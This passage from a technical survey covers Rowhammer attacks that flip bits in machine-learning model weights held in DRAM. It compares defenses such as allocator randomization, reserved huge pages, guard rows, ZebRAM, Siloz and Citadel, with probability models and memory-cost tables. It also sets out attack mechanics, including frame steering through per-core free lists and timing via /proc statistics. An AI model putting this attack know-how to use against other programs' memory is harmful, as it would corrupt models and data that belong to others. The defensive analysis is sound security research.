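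In all 16,500 loads, every prepared frame ended up where the attacker intended in the sequence of frames that the victim received. Stray flips could crash the victim, which an operator might notice, but this happened in fewer than 3% of the runs on classifiers with 16 frames and never with the language models. These results come from one desktop and apply only to models whose parameters are in main memory.

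### Any bit or an exact bit

Abumandour and colleagues give a simple probability model for how flippable the memory has to be. The attacker has tested $m$ frames, in which each cell is independently flippable with probability $p$. The victim's $L$ target bits are spread over $C$ pages. The attacker divides the tested frames evenly among these pages, so each page has $m/C$ candidate frames.

If page $c$ contains $L_c$ target bits, a candidate frame has no flippable cell under any of them with probability $(1-p)^{L_c}$. All $m/C$ candidates fail with probability $(1-p)^{L_c m/C}$. Multiplying this over all the pages gives the probability that the attacker can't place even one useful flip. The chance of placing at least one is therefore

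$$P_{\text{any}} = 1 - (1-p)^{mL/C}$$

Now suppose the attack needs $r$ exact bits, each in a different page. Each bit has $m/r$ candidate frames, and only one position in each frame is any use. All $r$ bits have to land, so

$$P_{\text{exact}} = \left(1 - (1-p)^{m/r}\right)^r$$

A small model might have 400 biases of 32 bits each, spread over ten pages. Then $L$ is 12,800, $C$ is 10, and an average target page has 1,280 target bits. An attacker who tests 1 GiB has $m$ = 262,144 frames. If only 0.01 bits per million are flippable, then $p = 10^{-8}$ and the gigabyte has about 86 flippable cells. The chance of placing one specific bit on a flippable cell is about $mp$, or 0.26%. The chance of placing at least one of the target bits, $P_{\text{any}}$, is about $1 - e^{-3.36}$, or 96.5%, because the exponent $mL/C$ is about 336 million and multiplying it by $p$ gives 3.36.

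The same calculation at other flip rates gives:

| Flippable bits per million | Any target bit | One exact bit | Two exact bits | Ten exact bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33 | nearly 100% | 99.98% | 97% | 0.4% |
| 1 | nearly 100% | 23% | 1.5% | $1.3 \times 10^{-14}$% |
| 0.01 | 96.5% | 0.26% | 0.0002% | $1.5 \times 10^{-34}$% |
| 0.001 | 28.5% | 0.03% | 0.000002% | $1.5 \times 10^{-44}$% |

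The first row is the median of 40 DDR4 modules tested with Blacksmith, a hammering tool. The least vulnerable module had 0.11 flippable bits per million. Cutting the number of flippable bits to 1/3,300 of the median would practically end attacks that need two exact bits, but would barely hinder an attacker who can use any target bit. To stop CoarseHammer, a defender would have to leave only a handful of flippable bits per gigabyte or keep the attacker from lining them up with the weights.

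The formulas somewhat overstate the contrast. A single landed flip doesn't always ruin a model, and in simulations at 0.01 flippable bits per million, CoarseHammer reduced models to chance accuracy in up to 84% of runs, depending on the model. $P_{\text{exact}}$ also treats the attacker's list of bits as fixed, whereas DeepHammer chooses its bits after learning which cells are flippable. At the two lowest flip rates in those simulations, DeepHammer landed more flips than CoarseHammer on every classifier. But its flips were in ordinary 8-bit weights, and at the lowest rate they never reduced a model to chance accuracy.

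### Making frame reuse less predictable

Abumandour and colleagues suggest randomizing the order in which each core reuses free frames, which needs no new hardware. They expect it to reduce speed somewhat and increase fragmentation, but they didn't measure either effect.

The benefit of random frame selection depends on how many frames the kernel chooses from. If it picked at random from 1 GiB of free memory (262,144 frames), an average of 227 × 16 / 262,144, or about 0.014, of Llama-3.2-3B's 227 target pages would land in the attacker's 16 prepared frames, compared with 15.6 in the real attack. But if the kernel shuffled only the short per-core list, an attacker could fill much of that list with prepared frames, and shuffling would help little.

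Random placement also does not remove the flippable cells. At the median rate of 33 flippable cells per million, about two thirds of all frames would contain at least one if the cells were spread evenly. An attacker could hammer far more memory and hope to hit something useful, but this would take much longer and would probably corrupt unrelated programs.

*Mitigating Rowhammer attacks with software diversity* (Wiesinger, 2018) describes an older defense, page sacrifice, in which the kernel randomly leaves neighboring blocks free when it allocates memory. The kernel can use those blocks again once the program frees the allocated block. Wiesinger built and benchmarked a Linux version, but the defense predates attacks that tolerate uncertain placement, so it's unclear how well it would work against CoarseHammer.

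Starting Linux with `page_alloc.shuffle=1` shuffles the buddy allocator's free lists at boot, which could make it harder for an attacker to choose where private weights land. The option's developers mainly wanted to improve performance on machines that use DRAM as a cache for slower memory. The commit that added it, *mm: shuffle initial free memory*, describes the security benefit as hard to quantify and reports a 7% loss of throughput in one database test. The option is off by default, and Canal (2024) corrected the kernel documentation to list the boot setting as the only way to turn it on.

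Shuffling does very little against steering because its blocks are far too large. By default the kernel shuffles whole 4 MB blocks and leaves the 1,024 frames inside each one in order. *mm: maintain randomization of page free lists*, a follow-up change by Williams, puts freed blocks at a random end of their list, but only blocks of that size. Single frames still go through the per-core list in last-in, first-out order, which CoarseHammer relies on.

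### Randomizing addresses and loading order

Address space layout randomization (ASLR) changes the virtual addresses of a program's heap and other regions each time the program starts, but the kernel still assigns physical frames in the order in which the program touches its pages. ASLR added some uncertainty in the CoarseHammer tests because it changed which heap pages held the target parameters. Over 40 loads of ResNet18, the target pages received their frames at 79 different positions in the sequence, all within a span of 262. The attacker covered the most likely positions with prepared frames and hammered every one without knowing which page it held.

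A loader could add much more randomness without any change to the kernel. It could reserve one region for the whole model and touch the pages in random order before filling them, which would take little effort to try. An 8-bit Llama-3.2-3B has about 781,000 pages, so an attacker's 16 prepared frames would receive an estimated 0.005 target pages on average, though the attacker could improve the odds by preparing more frames.

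Operators can also make the victim's progress harder to follow by mounting `/proc` with the `hidepid` option, which hides the victim's memory statistics from other users. CoarseHammer timed its steering by reading these statistics, which Linux normally shows to every user. Hiding them removes only the easiest signal, since DeepVenom's attacker followed the loader through timing differences in the processor's cache.

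### Reserving huge pages at boot

A more robust solution is to store the weights in huge pages of 2 MiB or 1 GiB, which Linux can reserve at boot and keep in a pool separate from the ordinary supply of frames. Small frames that the attacker releases don't enter this pool, so the attacker can't use the per-core list to choose where the weights go. The 1 GiB pages need to be reserved early because each is 256 times the size of the buddy allocator's largest block, and that much contiguous free memory is hard to find once the server has been running for some time.

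The size of a page also determines how much of it a program outside the page can disturb by hammering. With the 256 KiB global rows of a typical 32-bank system, a 2 MiB page covers 8 rows and a 1 GiB page covers 4,096. *SLasH-DSA* gives an address mapping for its test machine that is consistent with this row size. If the rows in a huge page are physically consecutive, an outside program can disturb only the rows within the blast radius of either end.

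| Page size | Global rows | Exposed at blast radius 1 | Exposed at blast radius 2 | Exposed at blast radius 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 MiB | 8 | 2 (25%) | 4 (50%) | 8 (100%) |
| 1 GiB | 4,096 | 2 (0.05%) | 4 (0.1%) | 12 (0.3%) |

Zhang and colleagues report a blast radius of up to six, at which every row in a 2 MiB page is within reach of rows outside it. Larger global rows expose the page at a smaller blast radius. *CAn't Touch This* (2016) describes rows that hold two to four frames' worth of data. At four, a 2 MiB page covers only four global rows in a 32-bank system, so a blast radius of two exposes the whole page. In either case, almost all of a 1 GiB page is interior, out of reach of rows outside it. Even an attacker who knows every flippable cell in the interior can't hammer those cells without access to a nearby row.

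Abumandour and colleagues tested ordinary heap memory, so they did not measure how well reserved huge pages work as a defense. The case for reserved huge pages is inferred from how Linux allocates memory and from this geometry. The DRAM chip's private row mapping could also put some exposed rows away from the ends.

The server has to put all of its parameters in the huge pages. PyTorch normally allocates them on the heap, and an operator who moves only the large weight matrices would leave CoarseHammer's targets, the small high-precision arrays, on the heap, where the attacker can still influence their placement. Protecting just those arrays is another option. Other programs can request any free huge pages in the pool, so the server should claim the whole pool at startup, or the operator should limit how much other programs can take.

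The main drawback is stranded memory, which the server reserves but doesn't use, so other programs can't use it either. An 8-bit ResNet18, with 11.2 million parameters, takes up about 11 MiB and would leave 99% of a 1 GiB page empty, so small models should share a page if their owners trust each other. A language model that fills many gigabytes would leave at most part of its last page unused. If its pages are adjacent in physical memory, the boundaries between them aren't exposed to other programs. Allocators such as Citadel automatically separate programs by DRAM row, in units smaller than 1 GiB.

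The two outer edges still need protection. With 256 KiB per global row and a blast radius of six rows, the server would have to keep weights out of the first and last 1.5 MiB of the region, or 3 MiB in total.

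## Empty guard rows around weight memory

Guard rows are the empty rows at the edges of a reserved region. Hammering still flips bits in them, but the flips do no harm because no program uses their contents. Programs also can't open guard rows, so with two of them between the weights and the attacker's memory, the closest row an attacker can open is three rows away from the weights.

A guard row has to be a whole global row, because the memory controller spreads each page over many banks. *Siloz* (Loughlin, Rosenblum and colleagues, 2023) kept guard rows empty by taking their pages out of use at startup, much as Linux retires faulty memory.

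### What guard rows cost

The cost depends almost entirely on how many edges the protected memory has. If every data row has its own $g$ guard rows, in a striped pattern, the share of memory lost is $g/(g+1)$. One guard row per data row costs 50%, and two cost 67%. A contiguous block of $R$ data rows needs guard rows only at its two ends, so it loses

$$\frac{2g}{R+2g}$$

The server that Saxena and colleagues used has 128 banks and 8 KiB rows, which makes each global row 1 MiB. A 16 GiB model fills 16,384 of these rows. Two guard rows at each end leave 4 of 16,388 rows empty, or about 0.02%. The table gives this share for other layouts on the same server.

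| Layout | 1 guard row | 2 guard rows | 4 guard rows | 6 guard rows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every data row separate | 50% | 67% | 80% | 86% |
| Separate 4 MiB pieces | 33% | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| One 15 MiB block (8-bit VGG-16) | 12% | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| One 16 GiB block | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

The last line assumes 16 GiB of consecutive free rows. Memory on a long-running server is usually too fragmented for that, because the kernel can't move some of its own pages and a single one can interrupt a long run of free rows. If the server instead took whatever 4 MiB pieces the buddy allocator had free, two guard rows at each end of every piece would double the model's footprint to 32 GiB. The operator therefore has to reserve the block at boot, as with huge pages.

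### ZebRAM

In *ZebRAM*, Konoth, Oliverio and colleagues (2018) alternated data rows with guard rows throughout a virtual machine's memory, the layout that gives up the most memory. They argued that it is too hard to decide which data to separate from which, since even the kernel and ordinary programs share the page cache. Placing guard rows beside every data row removes the need to decide, so a server could protect its weights without knowing where they are.

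ZebRAM puts ordinary data in the even-numbered rows and uses the odd-numbered rows as guards. An attacker who hammers an even row can then flip bits only in odd rows. The hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machine, remaps the even rows so that they look like one continuous stretch of memory to the guest system. Linux can allocate memory as usual, but it can't use huge pages, and this accounts for most of ZebRAM's 4–5% slowdown on standard processor benchmarks.

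To avoid wasting half the memory, ZebRAM uses the odd rows as swap space, where the operating system puts pages it hasn't used recently. Before writing a page there, ZebRAM computes an error-correcting code and, optionally, a cryptographic hash that it stores in an even row. When the system needs the page again, ZebRAM checks it and copies it back to an even row. The code can repair one flipped bit in each 64-bit word and detect two, and the hash detects any errors the code misses.

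Using the guard rows as swap space creates a second danger, because reading them frequently could hammer the even rows. ZebRAM therefore keeps a cache of swapped pages in the even rows, which takes up 2% of their capacity by default. An attacker has to push everything out of this cache before reading the same swap row again.

Konoth and colleagues wrote an attack for this layout and ran it five times for six hours each. It caused 20,396 bit flips in the swap space. ZebRAM detected all of them and corrected all but six, which came in pairs within the same word. A 24-hour attempt to hammer the even rows through the swap space caused no flips.

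ZebRAM becomes much slower once a program needs more than the even rows can hold. In tests with the Redis database on a 4 GB virtual machine, the slowdown was at most 10% when the data filled 44% of memory. At 70%, Redis took 3 times as long with the error-correcting code alone and 3.9 times as long with the hash added. When the system swapped to a solid-state disk instead of the guard rows, Redis took about 30 times as long.

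A large language model would probably slow down more than Redis. Most such models read nearly all of their weights, in the same order, for every word they generate. If the weights don't quite fit in the even rows, the system keeps evicting pages shortly before the model reads them again. A 16 GiB model has about 4.2 million pages. With all its checks on, ZebRAM took a median of about 10 microseconds to bring back a page. At that rate, fetching every page from swap would take about 40 seconds per word.

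Saxena and colleagues argue that guard rows can no longer hold data. Researchers have observed up to seven flips in one 64-bit word, far more than ZebRAM's code can repair. ZebRAM's hash would still detect the damage, but the data would be lost. Losing weights matters less than losing most other data because the server can read a clean copy from disk.

They also argue that an attacker could now hammer through the swap space, since reading a page takes microseconds and a few thousand activations are enough to flip bits in modern memory. At 10 microseconds each, 6,400 reads fit into one 64-millisecond refresh interval. But this leaves out ZebRAM's cache, which held about 10,000 pages on the test machine and would have to be cleared between reads of the same row. The argument is therefore convincing for a simpler swap design but not for ZebRAM as built. The slowdown alone is reason enough for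 a model server to leave the guard rows empty.

### Guarding only selected memory

Two other defenses from 2018 put guard rows only around the buffers that attackers were using. *GuardION*, by van der Veen, Lindorfer and colleagues, protects Android phones, on which any app could request buffers that bypass the processor's cache. Every read from such a buffer goes straight to DRAM, which makes hammering easy. GuardION adds an empty row before and after each continuous piece of buffer memory, so the app can flip bits only in its own buffer or the guard rows.

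Protecting a 4 KB buffer this way takes up three 64 KB rows. But these buffers are a small part of a phone's memory, and the protection used only 2.2 MB of extra memory on average across 22 benchmark apps. The worst slowdown was 6.6%. On average the apps ran 5.8% faster, probably because GuardION made it safe to restore the larger allocations that Google had disabled after an earlier attack.

*Throwhammer* (Tatar, Konoth and colleagues, 2018) showed that network traffic can flip bits in a server whose network card lets remote computers read and write its memory directly. The paper's defense, ALIS, uses empty guard rows to isolate the card's buffers from the rest of memory.

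Both defenses surround the memory the attacker can hammer. This is less practical on a server, where an ordinary program can flush its own data from the processor's cache and hammer any memory it has. Guard rows would have to surround everything that untrusted programs use, so surrounding the weights instead needs far fewer of them.

The closest precedent for placing empty guard rows around weights is how Loughlin and colleagues protected the tables that control which physical memory each virtual machine can reach. They set aside 32 consecutive global rows on each processor socket, put the tables in one row and left the other 31 empty. This took only 0.024% of memory because the tables are small. When they tested the layout by hammering rows, bits flipped in unprotected rows of the same subarray but not in the protected ones.

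The same layout could protect the small high-precision parameters that CoarseHammer targets. On Loughlin and colleagues' server, a global row holds 1.5 MiB, or 384 pages. Of the models in the CoarseHammer hardware tests, Gemma-2-2B had the most pages with target bits, 289. The loader could therefore fit all the target pages of any of those models into one row and reserve 48 MiB in total. This would leave the 8-bit weights exposed to attacks such as DeepHammer, but it would use little memory and suit a server that can't find a contiguous block for the whole model.

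### How many guard rows are enough

Loughlin, Saroiu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Stop! Hammer Time* that the number of guard rows between two security domains must be at least the blast radius. In 2018, one row seemed enough. Across many vulnerable modules, Konoth and colleagues had seen flips only in rows directly next to the aggressor row, and van der Veen and colleagues thought flips further away were unlikely ever to occur.

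That assumption failed when Google's *Introducing Half-Double* (2021) announced an attack that reaches past the adjacent row. Kogler, Juffinger and colleagues detail the attack in *Half-Double* (2022). It combines many activations of a row two away from the victim with just a few of the row in between. On recent Chromebooks with both error correction and Target Row Refresh, a complete attack took less than 45 minutes on average.

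A defender needs at least two guard rows against Half-Double, because the memory chip can open a guard row even though the attacker can't. Target Row Refresh opens each row it refreshes, so the chip's own defense can supply the few activations of the guard row that the attack needs. In *SALT*, Qureshi (2026) identifies these uncounted activations as the main weakness that Half-Double exploits. Saxena and colleagues use two guard rows, while Loughlin and colleagues recommend four for current server modules.

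Qureshi's Ripple attack casts doubt on whether even a fixed number of guard rows is enough. It targets Per-Row Activation Counting, a recent addition to the DDR5 standard. The chip counts each row's activations and refreshes two rows on either side when the count gets too high. Unlike Target Row Refresh, it also counts the activations that its own refreshes cause. But rows three or more away get no extra refreshes, so an attacker can keep opening a single row and their small losses of charge will add up until the next ordinary refresh.

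In Qureshi's model, one activation costs the adjacent row one unit of charge, and the loss shrinks by a factor $E$ with each further row. After $K$ activations, a row at distance $d$ has lost

$$L(d) = K \cdot E^{1-d}$$

Earlier studies put $E$ between 2 and 10. About 625,000 activations fit into DDR5's 32-millisecond refresh interval. The row at distance three would lose 6,250 units if $E$ is 10 and 156,000 if $E$ is 2. A chip configured for a threshold of 1,000 activations on each side of a victim row should allow a loss of at most 2,000 units, so the loss would be about 3 to 78 times the limit.

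The same formula gives a number of guard rows. With $g$ guard rows, the nearest weights are at distance $g+1$ and lose $K \cdot E^{-g}$ units. If a bit flips after a loss of $T$ units, the defender needs

$$g > \frac{\log(K/T)}{\log E}$$

Splitting the activations among several rows doesn't help the attacker in this model, because the limit of 625,000 applies to the whole bank.

| Loss that flips a bit ($T$) | Guard rows if $E$ = 10 | If $E$ = 5 | If $E$ = 2 |
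| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 500 | 4 | 5 | 11 |

Qureshi derived the Ripple attack from this model but did not carry it out on real chips. The model also leaves out the small extra loss from the refreshes themselves. But earlier tests of LPDDR4 chips support the basic claim that disturbance reaches past two rows, since they found a few flips as far as six rows from the aggressor. $E$ is hard to measure for DDR5 because those chips correct some errors internally before anyone can see them.

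For a large contiguous model, uncertainty about the blast radius hardly matters. Eleven guard rows at each end of the 16 GiB model take up 22 MiB, or 0.13%. Some studies model the loss as falling more slowly, with the square of the distance. At a threshold of 2,000, that would require 17 guard rows at each end, or 34 MiB, so the operator can overestimate the radius and still use little memory. With striping, eleven guard rows per data row would take up 92% of memory, so every increase in the blast radius makes a design like ZebRAM less practical.

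Guard rows are a poor defense against ColumnDisturb, the weaker effect that travels along the column wiring. Qureshi cites flips up to 446 rows from the aggressor row in DDR4. Guarding that distance at both ends would take 892 MiB, about 5% of the protected region. For now, ordinary refresh seems to be the main protection, because it restores cells in much less time than the effect took to appear in Bai and colleagues' tests.

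### Finding out which rows are neighbors

Guard rows work only if they are physically next to the data they protect, and consecutive memory addresses or row numbers don't guarantee this. GuardION's prototype relied on consecutive addresses filling consecutive rows, which is true of most phone chips but not of servers.

The memory controller first combines address bits to choose a bank, a step known as address hashing. In simple mappings this leaves the row number unchanged. But on the Intel Skylake servers that Loughlin and colleagues studied, two separate address ranges alternate every 16 global rows. A model that occupies only one of these ranges has another program's data next to it every 16 rows. With two guard rows at each end of every piece of the model, the memory lost to guard rows rises from 0.02% to 20%. The operator can avoid this by reserving both ranges. The same problem can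 affect a 1 GiB huge page, whose rows aren't necessarily consecutive on these servers.

The memory module then makes its own changes to the row number. In the table, bit 0 is the lowest bit.

| Change | What happens to the row | Where it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mirroring | Bits 3 and 4 trade places, as do 5 and 6, and 7 and 8 | Every second rank (group of chips) on DDR4 |
| Inversion | Bits 3 to 9 flip | One half of each DDR4 row |
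| Scrambling | Bits 1 and 2 flip if bit 3 is 1 | Some manufacturers |
| Repair | A spare row replaces a faulty one | About 0.15% of rows in one study of server modules |

Suppose a model starts at row 16, with rows 14 and 15 as guards. On a mirrored rank, row 16 moves to position 8, while the guards move to positions 22 and 23. Row 7 stays at position 7, next to the model's first row. If row 7 belongs to an attacker, the guards don't protect row 16 on that rank, even though they do on the other one.

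A more careful layout can account for the first three changes. These changes keep each group of eight rows together, and they keep every row within its block of 1,024 rows if the block starts at a multiple of 1,024. The operator could give the model whole blocks of this kind and leave the first eight and last eight rows of each one empty. Inversion swaps those two groups, but both are empty, so eight guard rows remain at each physical end. The guard rows take up 1.6% of each block. The layout follows from the bit changes, but an operator should still test it on the actual modules.

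Repaired rows are harder to handle because the spare row can be anywhere the manufacturer put one, while the memory controller still uses the old address. Loughlin and colleagues rely on subarray boundaries for most of their isolation, so only repairs that move a row into another subarray could break that part of it, and they found no sign of any. Guard rows are more vulnerable to repairs because even one within the same subarray can move a row of weights away from its guards.

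Loughlin and colleagues suggest removing the affected pages from use and expect to lose little memory. For guard rows, the loss could be larger than 0.15%. If each page is spread over 32 banks and the repaired rows are scattered randomly, about 5% of pages would have some data in a repaired row.

Defenders can recover the true layout in two stages. To find the controller's mapping, they can time pairs of memory accesses. Alternating reads between two rows of the same bank are slow because the bank must close one row before opening the other. Loughlin and colleagues instead adapted existing drivers that translate addresses for some Intel processors. The startup settings determine this mapping, so the server can save the result and reuse it until someone changes the settings or the installed memory.

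The defender can find the physical order of rows inside the chip by hammering test rows and recording which other rows flip, since those rows are physical neighbors. If hammering repeatedly causes no flips across a particular boundary, that boundary probably separates two subarrays. Loughlin and colleagues saw this at every multiple of 1,024 rows. A large customer may also be able to get subarray sizes from the manufacturer. One major cloud provider confirmed to the researchers that DRAM vendors can share them.

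DDR5 makes part of finding adjacent rows easier, because the standard requires each chip to undo address mirroring and inversion. But the chip's internal error correction can hide the bit flips that the hammering test depends on, so finding no flips doesn't prove that two rows are far apart.

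## Allocators that give each process or virtual machine its own DRAM rows

Once an operator knows which rows are neighbors, the memory allocator can keep programs' memory apart automatically. It assigns each memory request to a security domain and serves the request only from that domain's rows. The designs differ mainly in what they treat as a domain, which ranges from all user memory to a single page.

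### Separating the kernel, then separating processes

According to *TeleHammer* (2019), CATT, the allocator in *CAn't Touch This*, splits each DRAM bank into two domains, one for the kernel and one for user memory, and allocates from one or the other depending on what the memory is for. It was designed to protect page tables and other kernel data, because an attacker who flips the right bits there can take over the machine. CATT ran on x86 and ARM processors with almost no slowdown.

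CATT leaves model weights exposed because the serving program and the attacker's program are both user programs, so their pages share the user part of each bank and can lie in neighboring rows. *CATTmew* (2018) points out that the same idea could separate individual processes or virtual machines, but CATT implements only the split between kernel and user memory.

CATT's separation of kernel and program memory is incomplete because the kernel shares some buffers, such as those for video, with programs. CATT places these buffers among the kernel's rows because the kernel allocates them, but a program that shares a buffer can access it any number of times. The CATTmew attack used such buffers to hammer kernel memory from an ordinary program.

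*PThammer* (2020) hammers kernel rows without a shared buffer. When a program uses an address whose translation the processor hasn't cached, the processor looks up the translation in the page tables, which are in kernel rows. A program that keeps forcing these lookups makes the processor repeatedly open kernel rows that the program has no permission to read. The researchers couldn't obtain CATT to test it, so their claim about CATT rests on its published design. The attack matters for weights because a program that corrupts its own page tables can gain write access to other programs' memory and change weights without hammering them.

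RIP-RH, a 2019 design, separates user processes by giving them dedicated areas of DRAM. This addresses the main threat to weights, an attacker's process next to the serving process. However, *TeleHammer* notes that RIP-RH doesn't protect the kernel or its page tables, so PThammer defeats it. RIP-RH also places each 4 KiB page in a single DRAM row. Saxena and colleagues point out that this doesn't work when the memory controller spreads each page over many banks, as it does in practically all current servers.

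### Siloz: a group of subarrays for each virtual machine

In their 2022 survey, Zhang and colleagues suggested building DRAM isolation into KVM, the hypervisor in the Linux kernel, because large cloud providers use it. Loughlin and colleagues did this a year later with Siloz, which gives every virtual machine its own subarrays. Siloz needs almost no guard rows because it relies on the electrical separation between subarrays.

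A single subarray would be an impractical unit, since it lies in one bank. Confining a page to one bank would mean giving up parallel access to many banks, which speeds up some programs by more than 18%. Siloz instead uses a subarray group, which takes at least one subarray from every bank attached to a processor socket. On the test server, the size of a group was

$$192 \text{ banks} \times 1{,}024 \text{ rows} \times 8 \text{ KiB} = 1.5 \text{ GiB}$$

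Each socket had 192 GiB of memory and therefore 128 groups.

Pages of 4 KiB and 2 MiB always fit inside one group on this server. Pages of 1 GiB often don't, because the controller's mapping jumps to a different set of rows every 768 MiB. Joining groups in pairs lets at least a third of the 1 GiB pages fit inside one pair, and the rest of the memory has to use smaller pages. An operator who wants to keep weights in reserved 1 GiB pages should check the mapping first, or use 2 MiB pages.

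Siloz manages the groups with Linux's existing support for non-uniform memory access (NUMA). In a NUMA server with several processor sockets, each processor reaches the memory on its own socket faster than the memory on another. Linux treats each socket's memory as a node with its own supply of free frames, and an administrator can restrict a program to certain nodes. Siloz divides each socket's memory into many logical nodes, each made of one or more subarray groups.

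At boot, Siloz works out which addresses belong to which group. An administrator then reserves some of the logical nodes for virtual machines using a Linux control group, which limits the resources that a set of processes can use. When a virtual machine starts, QEMU requests its memory with a special flag, and Siloz checks that QEMU has permission to use those nodes before allocating the memory. When the virtual machine shuts down, its frames return to the same nodes. A frame that one tenant releases therefore can't go directly to another running tenant, which also blocks steering methods that rely on recently freed frames.

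Siloz avoids CATT's mistake with shared buffers by placing pages according to who can access them. Pages that a virtual machine can read or write directly go in that machine's groups, and pages that it can reach only through the hypervisor stay in the host's groups. An attacker might still trick the hypervisor into hammering the host's rows. Loughlin and colleagues knew of no demonstration of this and noted that the hypervisor could slow down suspicious requests.

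The prototype applies this rule only to virtual devices, whose memory transfers the hypervisor carries out. A physical device that a virtual machine controls directly can read and write memory without going through the hypervisor, so Siloz would have to confine the device's transfers to the virtual machine's own groups and protect the tables that define those limits. This gap is significant for inference because virtual machines often control their graphics cards directly.

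### Protecting the nested page tables

The hypervisor keeps a second set of page tables for each virtual machine, called nested page tables, which translate the addresses the guest system uses as physical addresses into real ones. These tables restrict each virtual machine to its own memory. If a virtual machine could flip a bit in its own nested tables, it might gain access to a frame in another tenant's group, so giving tenants separate DRAM rows isn't enough to protect them.

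Siloz therefore keeps the page tables in the guarded row described earlier, with one such row for each socket. They fit because cloud providers usually give virtual machines memory in 2 MiB pages. Each table page has 512 entries, so it covers 1 GiB. A socket with 192 GiB needs about 192 table pages plus a few for the higher levels, and one global row on the test server holds 384.

Newer Intel and AMD processors can instead check the nested tables cryptographically, which would stop a virtual machine from using a corrupted table to escape its groups. But the check detects a bit flip only after it has happened, and depending on the firmware, a failed check could still make the server unavailable.

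### What Loughlin and colleagues measured

To test security, the researchers ran Blacksmith inside one subarray group on a processor socket with six memory modules. Bits flipped in every module but never outside the group. They left the server running for another 24 hours so that its routine error scan could find any flips they had missed.

The performance tests compared Siloz with ordinary KVM, using a virtual machine with 160 GiB of memory. Average running time changed by less than 0.5% across Redis, a large sorting job and two standard sets of processor benchmarks. Average throughput also changed by less than 0.5% in tests that included two databases and raw memory bandwidth. None of the tests ran a neural network, but the bandwidth result is encouraging because language models running on the main processor spend much of their time reading weights. Siloz affects where memory is allocated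 when a virtual machine starts and does little afterwards, so there's no obvious reason for a model to run slower.

The drawback of Siloz is stranded memory. A virtual machine that needs 512 MiB still reserves a 1.5 GiB group, and no other tenant can use the remaining 1 GiB. Loughlin and colleagues expect this to be tolerable because major cloud providers sell virtual machines in steps of a similar size. Sub-NUMA clustering, a startup setting on some servers, halves the group size by spreading each page over fewer banks. DDR5 can have more banks than DDR4, which would make the groups larger.

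### Citadel: reserving sixteen rows at a time

Saxena and colleagues wanted to isolate ordinary processes, most of which are far smaller than a subarray group. On ten servers in their research cluster, they counted an average of 108 processes per server, of which 75 used 32 MB or less. Giving each process its own 512 MiB group would reserve at least 54 GiB per server. Their allocator, Citadel, replaces the Linux buddy allocator and returns to guard rows, but reserves memory in large enough pieces that the guard rows waste little of it.

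The sizes in the table are for their test server, where a global row holds 1 MiB.

| Unit | What it contains | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain | All the memory of one control group, possibly in several places | Any |
| Chunk | 16 consecutive global rows, the least that Citadel normally reserves for one domain | 16 MiB |
| Zone | One or more adjacent chunks of the same domain, with two guard rows at the start | 16 MiB or more |
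| Zonelet | One data row and two guard rows, open to pages from any domain | 3 MiB |

Citadel uses zonelets for small domains because a whole chunk would waste memory. A domain that fills only one row of a 16-row chunk would leave 13 of the 14 usable rows unused. Several domains can safely share a zonelet's data row, because opening a row recharges its own cells and disturbs only the neighboring rows, which are empty. Each chunk can hold five zonelets. If Citadel divided all memory into zonelets, the server could support over 10 million one-page domains but would lose more than two thirds of its capacity.

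When a program asks for memory, Citadel goes through these steps:

1. If the domain has used less than 12 MB so far, Citadel gives it a page in a zonelet.
2. For a larger domain, it looks for a free page in the domain's existing zones.
3. If those are full, it tries to extend a zone into a free chunk next to it. This needs no new guard rows, because Citadel doesn't try to protect a domain from itself.
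4. If no neighboring chunk is free, it reserves a chunk elsewhere and leaves the first two rows empty.

When programs release memory, Citadel can return an empty chunk to the general supply, even from the middle of a zone, if the first two rows of the next chunk are also empty and can become guard rows. It never moves data to meet these conditions, which avoids the overhead of copying pages but leaves some memory stranded.

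With Citadel, an attacker can still release frames with flippable cells and hope the victim receives them, but this achieves little because the attacker no longer has access to any row close enough to hammer them.

### How much memory Citadel uses

Saxena and colleagues ran ten mixes of standard processor benchmarks and graph-analysis programs for two hours each on a server with 128 GB of DDR4 memory and 48 logical processor cores. Each mix had 24 to 256 main programs, some with hundreds of small background processes, and needed 31 to 112 GB of memory.

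Citadel was presented at MICRO, a computer architecture conference, in 2025. S3Wiki's *Citadel* (2026), an automatically generated record of the published abstract, gives an average memory overhead of 7.2% and no loss of performance. The 2024 preprint, which has the detailed results, reported 7.4%, or about 9.5 GB of the server's memory. Stranding accounted for 5.8 percentage points of that and guard rows for 1.6. The worst mix had an overhead of 15.8%. Raising the number of guard rows from two to four increased the average to only 9%, because large zones have many data rows for each guard row.

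For comparison, the researchers approximated Siloz by reserving 512 MB at a time without guard rows. This version could run only five of the ten mixes and stranded an average of 33% of the server's memory in those five. The comparison is a little unfair to Siloz, because Loughlin and colleagues designed it for virtual machines of several gigabytes and many of the test programs used less than 250 MB. It shows that subarray groups are a poor fit for isolating individual processes, but it gives little indication of how much memory they would strand in a cloud that rents out large virtual machines.

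Two features of the prototype make the 7.4% less certain. To stop attacks like PThammer, every page of page tables needs its own domain. Saxena and colleagues had not finished building this, so the prototype did not provide that protection, and they imitated its memory overhead by starting thousands of one-page dummy processes. They also disabled memory sharing between processes. This added almost no overhead in their tests, where fewer than 0.1% of pages were shared on average, but it could add far more on a server where many processes map one large model file.

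The test also assumed a simple order of rows inside the memory modules. Address mirroring and inversion can put the data from one global row in up to four physical places, so Citadel has to manage four related rows as a unit. Only eight of these units are guaranteed to be consecutive, and two of the eight have to be guards. Zones are also harder to extend, because two thirds of the chunks have three or four physical neighbors instead of two. Saxena and colleagues estimate that the overhead could approach 25% on servers that use mirroring and inversion.

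### A 16 GiB model under both designs

A model with 16 GiB of weights fills 16,384 global rows on the 128 GB server. It would exactly fill 32 subarray groups of 512 MiB, with no guard rows between them. The serving program also needs memory for its code, inputs and intermediate results, so it would take at least one more group and leave up to 512 MiB unused, or about 3% of the model's size. With the 1.5 GiB groups of Loughlin and colleagues' server, the weights would take 11 groups and leave 0.5 GiB for the program's other needs.

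The cost under Citadel depends on how many of the model's chunks are adjacent. In the worst case none are, and every 16-row chunk has only 14 usable rows. The model then needs

$$\left\lceil \frac{16{,}384}{14} \right\rceil = 1{,}171 \text{ chunks}$$

or 18,736 rows, which is about 2.3 GiB more than the weights themselves. The table leaves out the small amount of memory that Citadel would put in zonelets.

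| Arrangement | Memory reserved | Extra memory | Extra, relative to the model |
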